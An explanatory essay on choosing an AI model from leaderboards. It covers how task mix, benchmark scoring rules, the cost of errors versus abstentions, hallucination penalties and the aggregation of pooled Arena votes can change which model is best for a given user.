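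The balance of topics had not changed, so the reversals came from which questions represented each topic. A user could therefore match their task mix to a benchmark's categories exactly and still choose the wrong one of two nearly tied models. Zheng and Yang picked their questions to remove a particular pattern, so most users' requests would probably change the order less. Their evidence also comes from older tests with fixed answers and from open-weight families, which include many modified copies of the same models. But someone choosing among the first few models on a leaderboard is usually comparing near-ties, so the low reversal rate across all pairs should not reassure them much.

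### Does one general ability explain most scores?

The task mix would matter little if models differed mainly in one underlying ability. Suppose that model $m$'s score on task $k$ is

$$x_{m,k} = \lambda_k \, a_m + s_{m,k},$$

where $a_m$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the task depends on it (always a positive number), and $s_{m,k}$ is any strength or weakness that the model has on that task in particular. For a user with weights $v_k$, the model's total is

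$$a_m \sum_k v_k \lambda_k \; + \; \sum_k v_k \, s_{m,k}.$$

If the particular strengths are all zero, the model with the highest general ability comes first for every user. Otherwise, a model with lower general ability can come first only when its particular strengths on the user's tasks make up for the difference.

Cybersecurity benchmarks provide some evidence for this. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight benchmarks with a total of 23 tasks. They used principal component analysis to find the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in the scores. That pattern explained 95.25% of the variation. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way, and that adding tasks may not add much information.

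That share depends heavily on which models are compared. The ten models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as several much smaller models with 8 billion parameters. If general ability had a standard deviation of 20 points in such a varied group, and particular strengths had a standard deviation of 4, general ability would explain 400/416 of the variance, or 96%. But leaderboard users mostly choose among leading models. If general ability had a standard deviation of only 2 points in that group, and particular strengths still had one of 4, general ability would explain 4/20 of the variance, or 20%.

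The figure may mostly measure whether the models score low on the same tasks, rather than agreement about which models are better. Berriche and colleagues describe a table of 23 tasks by ten models, and they standardised its columns before the analysis. If the columns are the models, this step gives every model the same average and removes the differences in ability. For example, suppose A scores 20% on a hard task and 90% on an easy one, while B scores 25% and 85%. After standardising, the two models look identical and one component explains all the variance, although B is better at the hard task and A at the easy one.

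One ability score per model is not enough to predict answers to single questions. Zheng and Yang tested how many dimensions of ability they needed to predict held-back answers. One was an option, but their selection rule gave anywhere from 8 to 128, depending on the benchmark and on which half of the models they used. Some of these dimensions probably reflect shared ancestry, since models built from the same original tend to make the same mistakes. Fang, Li and colleagues found that performance in professional fields correlated only weakly with performance in language and reasoning, which also counts against a single ability.

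A general factor can therefore explain why a frontier model beats a very small one for almost any user, but it helps much less in choosing between the top two models on a leaderboard.

### When the name of a task is misleading

A user who wants to reweight a leaderboard has to match their own work to its categories, usually by name. But two tests of the same named task can produce quite different rankings. In both CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, models rate the severity of software flaws on the industry's standard scale. Berriche and colleagues found a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.29 between the two rankings of the same ten models. Ignoring ties, that means about 29 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. The correlation was 0.24 for a second shared task, working out who was behind an attack.

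Much of this disagreement comes from scoring rules. AthenaBench's published scoring code ignores any severity rating it cannot read, so a model loses nothing when it fails to give a usable answer. This affected nine of the ten models. When Berriche and colleagues counted each unreadable answer as the largest possible error, these models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points. A CTI-Bench task on the root causes of flaws has the same problem. Google's Gemma 4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions but scored 100% because both were correct. A security team that needed an answer every time would count the other 998 as failures and give it 0.2%.

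The researchers then reran all eight benchmarks, using the same prompting and scoring rules wherever the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. So when a task seems to favour one model, the cause may be how the benchmark's makers scored the answers, and a user with different standards has no reason to accept that scoring. How similar two tasks were in content only moderately predicted how closely their rankings agreed, with a correlation of 0.52.

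Arena's mathematics category has a different problem, because voters do not always choose the right answer. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to mathematical questions with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the checkers agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and people voted for the right one 74% of the time. In another 67%, both answers were right, but voters still picked a winner in more than half of these. They seem to have been judging the explanations, and the winning answers were often concise or clearly structured. MiniMax-M1 ranked first in mathematics by votes but fourth by accuracy. The top model in this category may therefore not be the best one for someone who only needs the correct answer.

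### A test on one organisation's own work

Epoch AI has avoided the problem of matching categories by testing models on jobs that its own staff do. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and the graders judge the results as they would a colleague's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. The two were also close on Epoch's general index, so the index was a good guide in this case.

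Even with equal averages, the two models could differ on particular tasks. If one had been better at graphics and the other at articles, a designer and a writer at Epoch should have chosen differently.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A user who picks the right model from a ranking may therefore still find its work inadequate.

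## When do error costs change which model is best?

The best model for a user depends on how bad a mistake would be for them compared with a larger bill, a longer wait or no answer. It may not be the model that gets more of their own tasks right than any other. A cheaper model may be nearly as accurate, and a model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong may do less harm than one that guesses.

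### The price of a mistake

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put all of these in dollars. For a single request, the user's loss is

$$C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E E + \lambda_A A,$$

where $C$ is the cost of running the model and $L$ is the time it takes. $E$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is 1 if the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer. The three $\lambda$'s are prices. The price of error, $\lambda_E$, is the user's error cost, which can differ from task to task.

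Suppose model A is cheap and model B is more accurate, both are equally fast, and neither abstains. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are their error rates, B is better when the mistakes it avoids are worth more than its extra running cost. The two are level at

$$\lambda_E^* = \frac{C_B - C_A}{e_A - e_B}.$$

If model A costs $0.02 a request and gets 20% wrong, while model B costs $0.12 and gets 8% wrong, each mistake avoided by using B costs $0.10/0.12, or about $0.83. B is the better choice for someone who would pay more than that to avoid a mistake.

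If B is slower than A, the break-even price rises, because the user's extra waiting time adds to B's running cost. If B takes a minute longer and the user values a minute at $0.50, B's extra cost goes from $0.10 to $0.60, and the break-even price becomes $0.60/0.12, or $5. The break-even price also rises when the models are closer in accuracy. If B got 19% wrong instead of 8%, the extra $0.10 would lower the error rate by only one percentage point, and the break-even price without the wait would be $10.

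Zellinger and Thomson also show how an organisation might estimate its price of error. For medical diagnosis, they start with an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They estimate from published figures on lawsuits and misdiagnoses that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs about $333 on average. That is the price for whoever pays the damages. The patient would presumably put it much higher, so the payer and the patient could need different models for the same diagnosis.

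### A test on hard mathematics

To find out how much an error has to cost in practice to change which model is best, Zellinger and Thomson gave six models 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition math problems. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other three were GPT-4.1 and two versions of Llama. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

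The paper gives two figures for the price of error above which reasoning models are the better choice. The figure is $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion, and $0.20 in the results section. Neither figure includes waiting time. Even $0.20 is small, because a mistake that makes a worker spend five minutes redoing the task costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

Waiting time makes much more difference. According to the results section, reasoning models generally come out ahead once a mistake costs more than $10, provided that a minute of waiting costs no more than $5. At $10 a minute, or $600 an hour, the threshold rises to $100. (The introduction gives $10 for this case.)

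Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model, because mistakes cost far more than running the model. If they are right, running costs seldom justify going against a leaderboard that measures accuracy on relevant tasks. But the models they compared differed widely in accuracy. The gaps near the top of a leaderboard are much smaller, so the break-even price can be many times higher. The thresholds that ignore waiting time also compare the average reasoning model with the average non-reasoning model, so they don't apply to any particular pair.

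A model can also be a poor choice on its own and a good one in combination. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, a kind of router that sends each question to one model first and passes it to a stronger one if the first is unsure. Ignoring waiting time, Qwen3 alone generally beat these cascades once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most cases, even with mistakes priced at up to $10,000. On its own, this Llama did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was much better at recognising which of its answers were wrong. (It also marked all the models' answers in this experiment, which may have flattered it slightly.)

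### Wrong answers and missing answers

A wrong answer and no answer lower an accuracy score equally. Most users would consider the wrong answer worse, because they may act on it instead of looking elsewhere.

A user can account for error costs by scoring a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as $-k$. If model A gets 60% of questions right and 35% wrong, model B gets 50% right and 15% wrong, and each abstains on the rest, their average scores are $0.60 - 0.35k$ and $0.50 - 0.15k$. A ranks above B on accuracy, but its average score is higher only when $k$ is below 0.5.

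This $k$ follows from Zellinger and Thomson's prices. Compared with getting a right answer, an abstention costs the user $\lambda_A$ and a wrong answer costs $\lambda_E$, so

$$k = \frac{\lambda_E - \lambda_A}{\lambda_A} = \frac{\lambda_E}{\lambda_A} - 1.$$

In the example, B is better when a wrong answer costs more than 1.5 times as much as an abstention. If looking something up after an abstention costs $2 and clearing up a mistake costs $50, $k$ is 24.

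*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, uses this kind of scoring with $k$ fixed at 1. It has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

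Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the original test, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the net score with 36%. The published rates make it possible to work out how often each model was wrong, and so what its score would be for other values of $k$:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if k = 0.25 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 29 | 0 | −78 |
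| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 27 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 28 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 11 | −6 | −50 |
| Abstaining every time | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns has a different best model among these four, though the one-point lead in the first of those columns is within rounding error. Claude 4.5 Haiku is ahead of GPT-5 at $k = 1$ despite giving less than half as many correct answers. But both scores are below zero, so a user with those error costs would do better to ask neither model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model declining every question would have come fourth out of 36. They suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would suit users for whom a wrong answer is one and a half times as bad as no answer.

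Rankings by accuracy and by hallucination rate have continued to differ. In one later set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a large rise in the net score with GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy had improved only modestly, but the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51%, so a ranking by accuracy would not have shown most of the improvement.

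In the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The difference between the two means it is wrong on about 12% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is a share of only the questions it did not get right, so it is wrong on less than 4% of all questions. A user with a high enough error cost should therefore prefer Carbon.

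No other model has a net score above 64, so Carbon's accuracy can't be much more than 65%. If it is 65%, Carbon overtakes Fable when $k$ reaches about 1.3; if it is 50%, when $k$ reaches about 2.9. So the ranking reverses once a wrong answer is somewhere between two and four times as bad as no answer, as it must be for many people who ask about law or medicine. Above a $k$ of about 6.6, Fable's score is negative. These questions are deliberately hard, though, and on easier ones Fable would have fewer chances to guess wrong.

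### False claims in financial research

A long report can answer the question well and still contain false statements, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 systems on 230 real requests for financial information and analysis, first without checking the facts and then after checking them. Each system combined a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions.

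The first score, out of 100, came from a list of criteria written for each question. For the second, language models split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the material that the system had retrieved and, where necessary, against outside sources. A confirmed error cost 3 points if it did not affect what the user had asked for, 12 if it weakened an important fact or comparison, and 25 if it overturned the main conclusion. An answer with an error of this last kind could score at most 60. The check changed which system came first:

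| System | Score before fact-check | Score after fact-check | Answers with a hallucinated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the Pi harness | 95.42 (1st) | 87.84 (4th) | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex CLI harness | 89.47 (5th) | 89.20 (1st) | 3.0% |

A hallucinated claim here is one that outside evidence contradicts and that nothing in the retrieved material supports.

Deductions for errors reversed the ranking of DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek led by 5.95 points before the deductions, which took 7.58 points from it and 0.27 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If every deduction had been less than about 81% of its actual size, DeepSeek would have stayed ahead, ignoring the cap of 60. A user who thinks errors are a quarter less serious than the researchers do should therefore still prefer DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol's final lead is only 1.36 points, and the two models' margins of error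 overlap.

Zhou and colleagues tested their deductions by showing financial experts pairs of answers without the scores. When the fact-check had reversed the order of a pair, the experts agreed with the new order 66% of the time and with the old one 20%. A flat deduction of 8 points for each hallucinated claim matched their verdicts in only 55% of these pairs, so the experts seem to have cared about the seriousness of the errors as well as their number.

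The harness mattered too. With Codex CLI, the same DeepSeek model came second after the fact-check, with 88.79 points, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the same harness. DeepSeek cost about $0.02 an answer and took 14.7 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.31 and took 6.3 minutes. Even if the two are equally good, a user who values waiting time at more than about $2 an hour is better off with the faster one. Someone who can do other work in the meantime may not mind the wait.

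A user who can't tolerate false claims might consider GPT-6 Astra instead. It came sixth, but only 0.9% of its answers contained a hallucinated claim. It would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol only if each answer with such a claim lost about 90 more points. The difference in hallucinations between the two models is also small, at about five answers out of 230.

### A separate cost for every question

In *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Half of the 15,000 questions have an answer. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should decline to answer them. A model earns 1 point for a right answer or a justified refusal and loses 2 points for an unnecessary refusal.

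They set these amounts by showing language models four questions at a time and asking which wrong answer would do the most harm and which the least. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, as Arena does with votes, and scaled the results to a median cost of 2. The costs range from 0.07 to 105. When 25 graduate students judged a sample of 1,500 questions in the same way, their ordering had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the models'. The correlation supports the order of the costs more than their size, since the researchers chose the median of 2.

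GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any of the other 19 models, but came 14th on the benchmark's main score. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first although it answered only 62% correctly. (The main score averages a model's points as more and more of its responses replace refusals, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.)

The published figures suggest that Sol fell because of the unanswerable questions, which make up half the benchmark, rather than the error costs. Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while Gemini declined 92%. If every response simply counted as right or wrong, with no error costs, Sol would be 19th. The full scoring moves it up from there, probably because it penalises unnecessary refusals. A user who asks few unanswerable questions has much less reason to avoid Sol.

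Lei and colleagues discuss two questions that show the drawbacks of each model's habits. One asked for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands but gave no diagnosis. Sol named a drug and Gemini declined; the benchmark's penalty for a mistake on that question is 14.56. The other asked when evidence counts as hearsay. Sol gave the standard legal answer, and Gemini declined again.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. It changed little when Lei and colleagues varied that penalty between 0.5 and 4, but clearly began to change at 8. Higher penalties favoured models that answer more often, such as Sol. Sol could be the better choice for a company where every refusal goes to an overworked support desk.

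More reasoning does not always help, though it did on the mathematics questions. With its reasoning mode on, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 went from answering 60% of the answerable questions correctly to 74%. But it went from declining 82% of the unanswerable ones to 58%, and its main score fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Zellinger and Thomson's test could not have shown this, because all their questions had answers.

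### How sure is sure enough?

Instead of choosing a more cautious model, a user can keep the same one and ignore the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure for this called EURO, short for expected utility renormalized by the oracle. The user sets a value for each of four outcomes: trusting a right answer, trusting a wrong one, rejecting a right one and rejecting a wrong one. Let $U_{ct}$ be what the user gains by trusting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and $U_{ca}$ what they gain by rejecting a wrong answer instead of trusting it. They should then trust an answer only when the probability that it is right is above

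$$\tau = \frac{U_{ca}}{U_{ct} + U_{ca}}.$$

If rejecting a wrong answer saves $9 and trusting a right one gains $1, trusting an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. EURO measures how good the decisions made with this threshold are, on a scale where 1 means the user trusts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

EURO compares ways of estimating confidence in the same model's answers, rather than comparing language models, and some of these methods change places as the stakes rise. On a set of exam questions, averaged over six models, the probability that a model assigned to its answer scored 0.90 at low risk, and an alternative called HRE scored 0.87. At high risk, the model's probability scored 0.54 and HRE scored 0.71. But an estimator that Subramani and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations was first or joint first at every level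 of risk.

### Does it help to tell a model the stakes?

The simplest remedy would be to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.1 to 100. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

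The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Their reported confidence did not change much. Telling them explicitly to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer for which the model's stated confidence was too low. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam and changed which model was best. When the models decided whether to answer, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at −0.52 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Under the rule it rose to −0.17, but GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero and took first place. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged only 51%, so it probably won because the rule discarded nearly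 all its answers. Gemini's averaged 89%, far above its accuracy, and the rule can't discard wrong answers given with high confidence.

Instructions without numbers have worked better, at least on questions that a model ought to decline. Lei and colleagues gave four models the UtilityBench questions with no added instruction, with a hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident, and with a request to weigh the consequences of a mistake first. These were the main scores:

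| Model | No instruction | Hint to decline if unsure | Request to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The plain hint helped every model. Asking the models to weigh consequences helped two of them a lot and the other two hardly at all. It also moved DeepSeek V4 Flash from last place to first, even though the error costs stayed the same.

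## Can an averaged leaderboard identify the best model for one person?

A user who dislikes the weights of a test-based leaderboard can change them, because its makers usually publish each model's score on each test. Differences of taste are harder to correct, because Arena's pooled votes don't show which users preferred what. Two populations with very different needs can therefore produce the same leaderboard, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't make it possible to distinguish them.

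### One 60-40 vote, several possible populations

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, which puts it about 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. The voters might be divided, with 60% always preferring A and 40% always preferring B. Or every voter might have the same 60% chance of choosing A in each battle. Both cases produce the same leaderboard, but B is the better model for 40% of voters in the first case and for none in the second.

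A second vote by the same person on the same two models helps distinguish divided voters from wavering ones. Extra votes from unidentified people don't, because each new vote has a 60% chance of going to A in both populations. Divided voters always repeat their first vote. Wavering voters choose A twice with probability $0.6^2$ and B twice with probability $0.4^2$, so their two votes agree only 52% of the time. If ten wavering people voted twice each, the chance that all ten would repeat their first vote is about 1 in 700.

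Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general result. Let $m$ be one person's chance of voting for A minus their chance of voting for B, so that it runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). Anonymous votes reveal only the average of $m$ over all voters. To learn how much $m$ varies from person to person, a platform has to compare two rates of disagreement:

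$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(m).$$

Two different people disagree 48% of the time in both populations. Among the divided voters, one person's two votes never disagree, so the two disagreement rates differ by 48 percentage points. The rates are equal among the wavering voters, because one person's two votes also disagree 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that when two populations produce the same anonymous votes, no test based on those votes can reliably distinguish them, however many votes there are.

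They add a third possibility, that many voters have no preference but have to choose anyway:

| Population | A's share of votes | One person's two votes agree | Better off with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Wavering: everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | nobody |
| Mostly indifferent: 20% always choose A, 80% choose at random | 60% | 60% | nobody |

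Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and each person votes on the pair twice. If nobody leans towards B, people would be expected to vote the same way both times at most 60% of the time. A higher rate would show that some people do lean towards B. An option to express no preference identifies indifferent voters directly. Arena offers one, but its scores don't show how many people used it.

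Repeat votes are also an imperfect measure of how firm a person's preference is. A person who remembers the first vote may repeat it, which makes a wavering voter look firm. Inattention makes a firm voter look wavering. *Users as Annotators* (2025) compares an attentive person who prefers A 60% of the time with one who always prefers A but pays attention to only a fifth of the questions and answers the rest at random. Both vote for A 60% of the time, and both repeat their vote 52% of the time. A is the better choice for both people, but getting A matters far more to the inattentive one, who always prefers it.

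### When the top three leaves people out

A user could try several of the leading models instead of only the first. Whether that is enough also depends on facts that the votes don't reveal. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with six models, called a to f, and two populations:

| Population | Share of users | Ranking, best model first |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60% | a b c d e f |
| | 40% | f e d c b a |
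| Ten groups | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

For every pair of models in both populations, 60% of users prefer the one earlier in the alphabet, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f both times. Suppose each user tries the top three and keeps the one they like best. In the population with ten groups, half of the users have a as their favourite, 30% have b and 20% have c, so everyone finds their favourite. In the population with two camps, 40% of users try only the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last.

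To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition called local stability from the theory of elections. A list of the top $k$ models is locally stable unless more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. The condition is meant to give any third of the users who agree on what they want a model on a list of three. With the two camps, the list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f would fix it. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models form a locally stable list for every $k$.

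Even a stable list can leave out many people's favourite models. The condition applies to one outside model at a time, so several groups, each just under the limit, could each have a different favourite that isn't on the list. The condition also only concerns which models are listed, so a user still has to try them to find out which one suits them.

The algorithm builds a list in rounds. It asks a sample of users to compare models and chooses a small set in which many of them like at least one model. It then sets those users aside and chooses the next set for the users who remain, until the list is full. The first round fills about half of the places, the second about a quarter, and so on. To produce a full ranking, the algorithm makes lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and joins them, leaving out repeats.

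The guarantee that Haghtalab and colleagues prove for this method is loose. For a single list of $k$ models, it limits the share of users who prefer the same outside model to roughly $16/k$, which is more than 100% for a top ten and so has no effect. The method did much better in simulations based on Arena's votes. These used 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and each simulated user had a ranking that varied randomly around the Bradley-Terry ranking for one category. When the variation was small, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with large variation it did not fail. The method's rankings met the condition at every length.

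The category rankings suggest a fairly harmless reason for the failures. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked sixth overall but first in categories that accounted for about 30% of the simulated users. That share is above the limits for lists of four (a quarter of users) and five (a fifth), but below a third. The model's final version ranked first overall, so many of these users probably lost little by missing the preview. The simulated users also differed mainly in what they asked about, so the test measures the effect of task mix more than that of taste.

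Arena could not apply the method to the votes it already has, because the algorithm must choose each user's next comparison in the light of their earlier answers. In one run it asked 39,080 simulated users for a median of 24 comparisons each. By contrast, Arena's data from January 2024 contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or fewer than three each, according to Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

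### How everyone's second choice can come first

A Bradley-Terry fit still produces a ranking when voters differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if every pair of models counts equally, the fit ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. Voting theorists call this order the Borda count, after an election rule that gives each candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

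The proof follows from how the fit works. At the best-fitting strengths, the wins that the formula predicts for each model add up to the wins it actually had:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\theta_c)}} \;=\; \sum_{c \neq a} (a\text{'s share of the votes against } c).$$

The left side increases with $\theta_a$, so a model with a higher average win rate must get a higher strength. Arena corrects for how often it shows each pair, which roughly restores the equal weighting that the theorem requires.

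Suppose there are three equally large groups of users and four models. The groups rank the models A-D-B-C, B-D-C-A and C-D-A-B. If everyone votes according to their ranking, these are the win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 67% | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| B | 33% | – | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| C | 67% | 33% | – | 33% | 44% |
| D | 67% | 67% | 67% | – | 67% |

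D ranks first even though every user prefers another model. It leads the other three, which tie, by 120 points, more than four times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in late November.

D may still be the best single model for all three groups to share, since nobody ranks it lower than second. That depends on how much more each group likes its favourite, which votes don't record. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 4/3 each, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win just over half of the votes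 against either alternative, so they come first in the Borda order.

The Borda order can also change when a new model enters, even if nobody changes their mind about the old ones. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, and a weak model C joins the leaderboard. The users who prefer A rank the three models A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C in 60% of votes, so its average win rate is 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70% and it takes first place.

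Ranking models by how many people like them best would avoid putting D first, but votes on pairs don't show how many people like each model best. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove this with a construction easy to check for three models. In one population, half the people rank them A-B-C and half C-B-A. In another, half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. Every pair splits 50-50 in both populations, but B is the favourite of nobody in the first and of half the people in the second. With more models, even full rankings of every set that leaves out one model may not reveal which model has the most first choices.

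Sometimes the votes at least show that the assumption of a single strength is wrong. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Bradley-Terry fits if and only if each model can be given a positive number such that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. In the six-model example, a beats b and b beats c at odds of 1.5 to 1, so a should beat c at 2.25 to 1, or 69%, when it actually wins 60% of the time. But this misfit is the same for the two camps as for the ten groups, so it doesn't show whether the top three serves everyone. A good fit doesn't prove that users agree either, because Bradley-Terry fits any mixture of tastes perfectly when there are only two models.

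### What an average can still do

The leaderboard is still useful to someone who knows nothing about how their taste differs from other people's. In the divided population, choosing A is right for 60% of users, and nobody could do better without knowing more about the user. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average value to users if individual tastes vary around each model's average independently and in the same way for every model. The order can be wrong when some models divide people more than others do. The average is a good starting guess only for users who resemble the voters.

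An averaged leaderboard is better for finding a safe choice than for finding one person's favourite. When there are only two models and everyone has a firm preference, the winner of the vote is the favourite of more people. With more than two models, the winner may be nobody's favourite, as with model D.

An average can also rule out models that nearly everyone rejects. A user who prefers a model to its rival more often than not gives it at least half of their votes in that pair. So if everyone votes equally often and the model gets a share $s$ of the votes, at most a fraction $2s$ of users can prefer it. A model 400 points behind the leader on Arena gets about 9% of the votes between the two, if the fitted scores are accurate for that pair, so at most about 18% of users can prefer it.

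This argument supports almost no conclusions about the leading models. The model ranked tenth on Arena in late November would get about 46% of the votes against the first. That share is compatible with as many as 92% of users slightly preferring the tenth model, though this is unlikely because the other 8% would have to vote for the leader every time.

Separate rankings for different kinds of prompt solve part of the problem. Suppose everyone prefers model A for code and model B for letters, and 60% of prompts are about code and the rest are about letters. A wins 60% of the votes overall, but separate rankings would show every user that A is better for code and B for letters. A system called Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts a ranking for each individual prompt.

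But two people can type the same request for a cover letter when one wants a brief letter and the other wants a warm one. Their votes enter the same ranking, however finely the leaderboard divides the prompts. If 60% of people want brevity and 40% want warmth, the ranking for cover letters has the original 60-40 problem. A prompt that asks for a short letter reveals some of the user's taste, but people don't always state their preferences and may not know them until they see two answers.

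*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes replacing the single ranking with a small portfolio of rankings, from which users could choose the one that suits them best. The Arena votes it used did not include voters' identities, so the researchers treated each vote as a separate user. Such data can show that votes fall into groups, but not that one person's votes stay in the same group from day to day.

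### What data would identify a person's best model

It is easier to find out whether anyone would be better off with B than whether a particular person would. For the first, a platform needs only a sample of votes in which it can link those cast by the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two votes from each person are enough to estimate how much people's preferences vary. The platform can use this estimate to judge how far to trust the average, but not to identify which users should ignore it.

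Linked votes could also improve the average itself. Aiyer and Shao assume that people vote more consistently the more they prefer one answer. With one vote per person, someone who strongly prefers B counts for little more than someone who moderately prefers it, because their chance of choosing B can't exceed 100%. Repeat votes on the same task show how consistent each person is, and so how strong their preference is. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value between any two models. If that difference is ten times smaller, each person has to cast a fixed number of extra votes, while a simpler method would need about a hundred times as many votes as before. But this identifies only the model that is best on average. The estimate for any one person is still rough because each person casts so few votes,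 and the errors cancel out only across many people.

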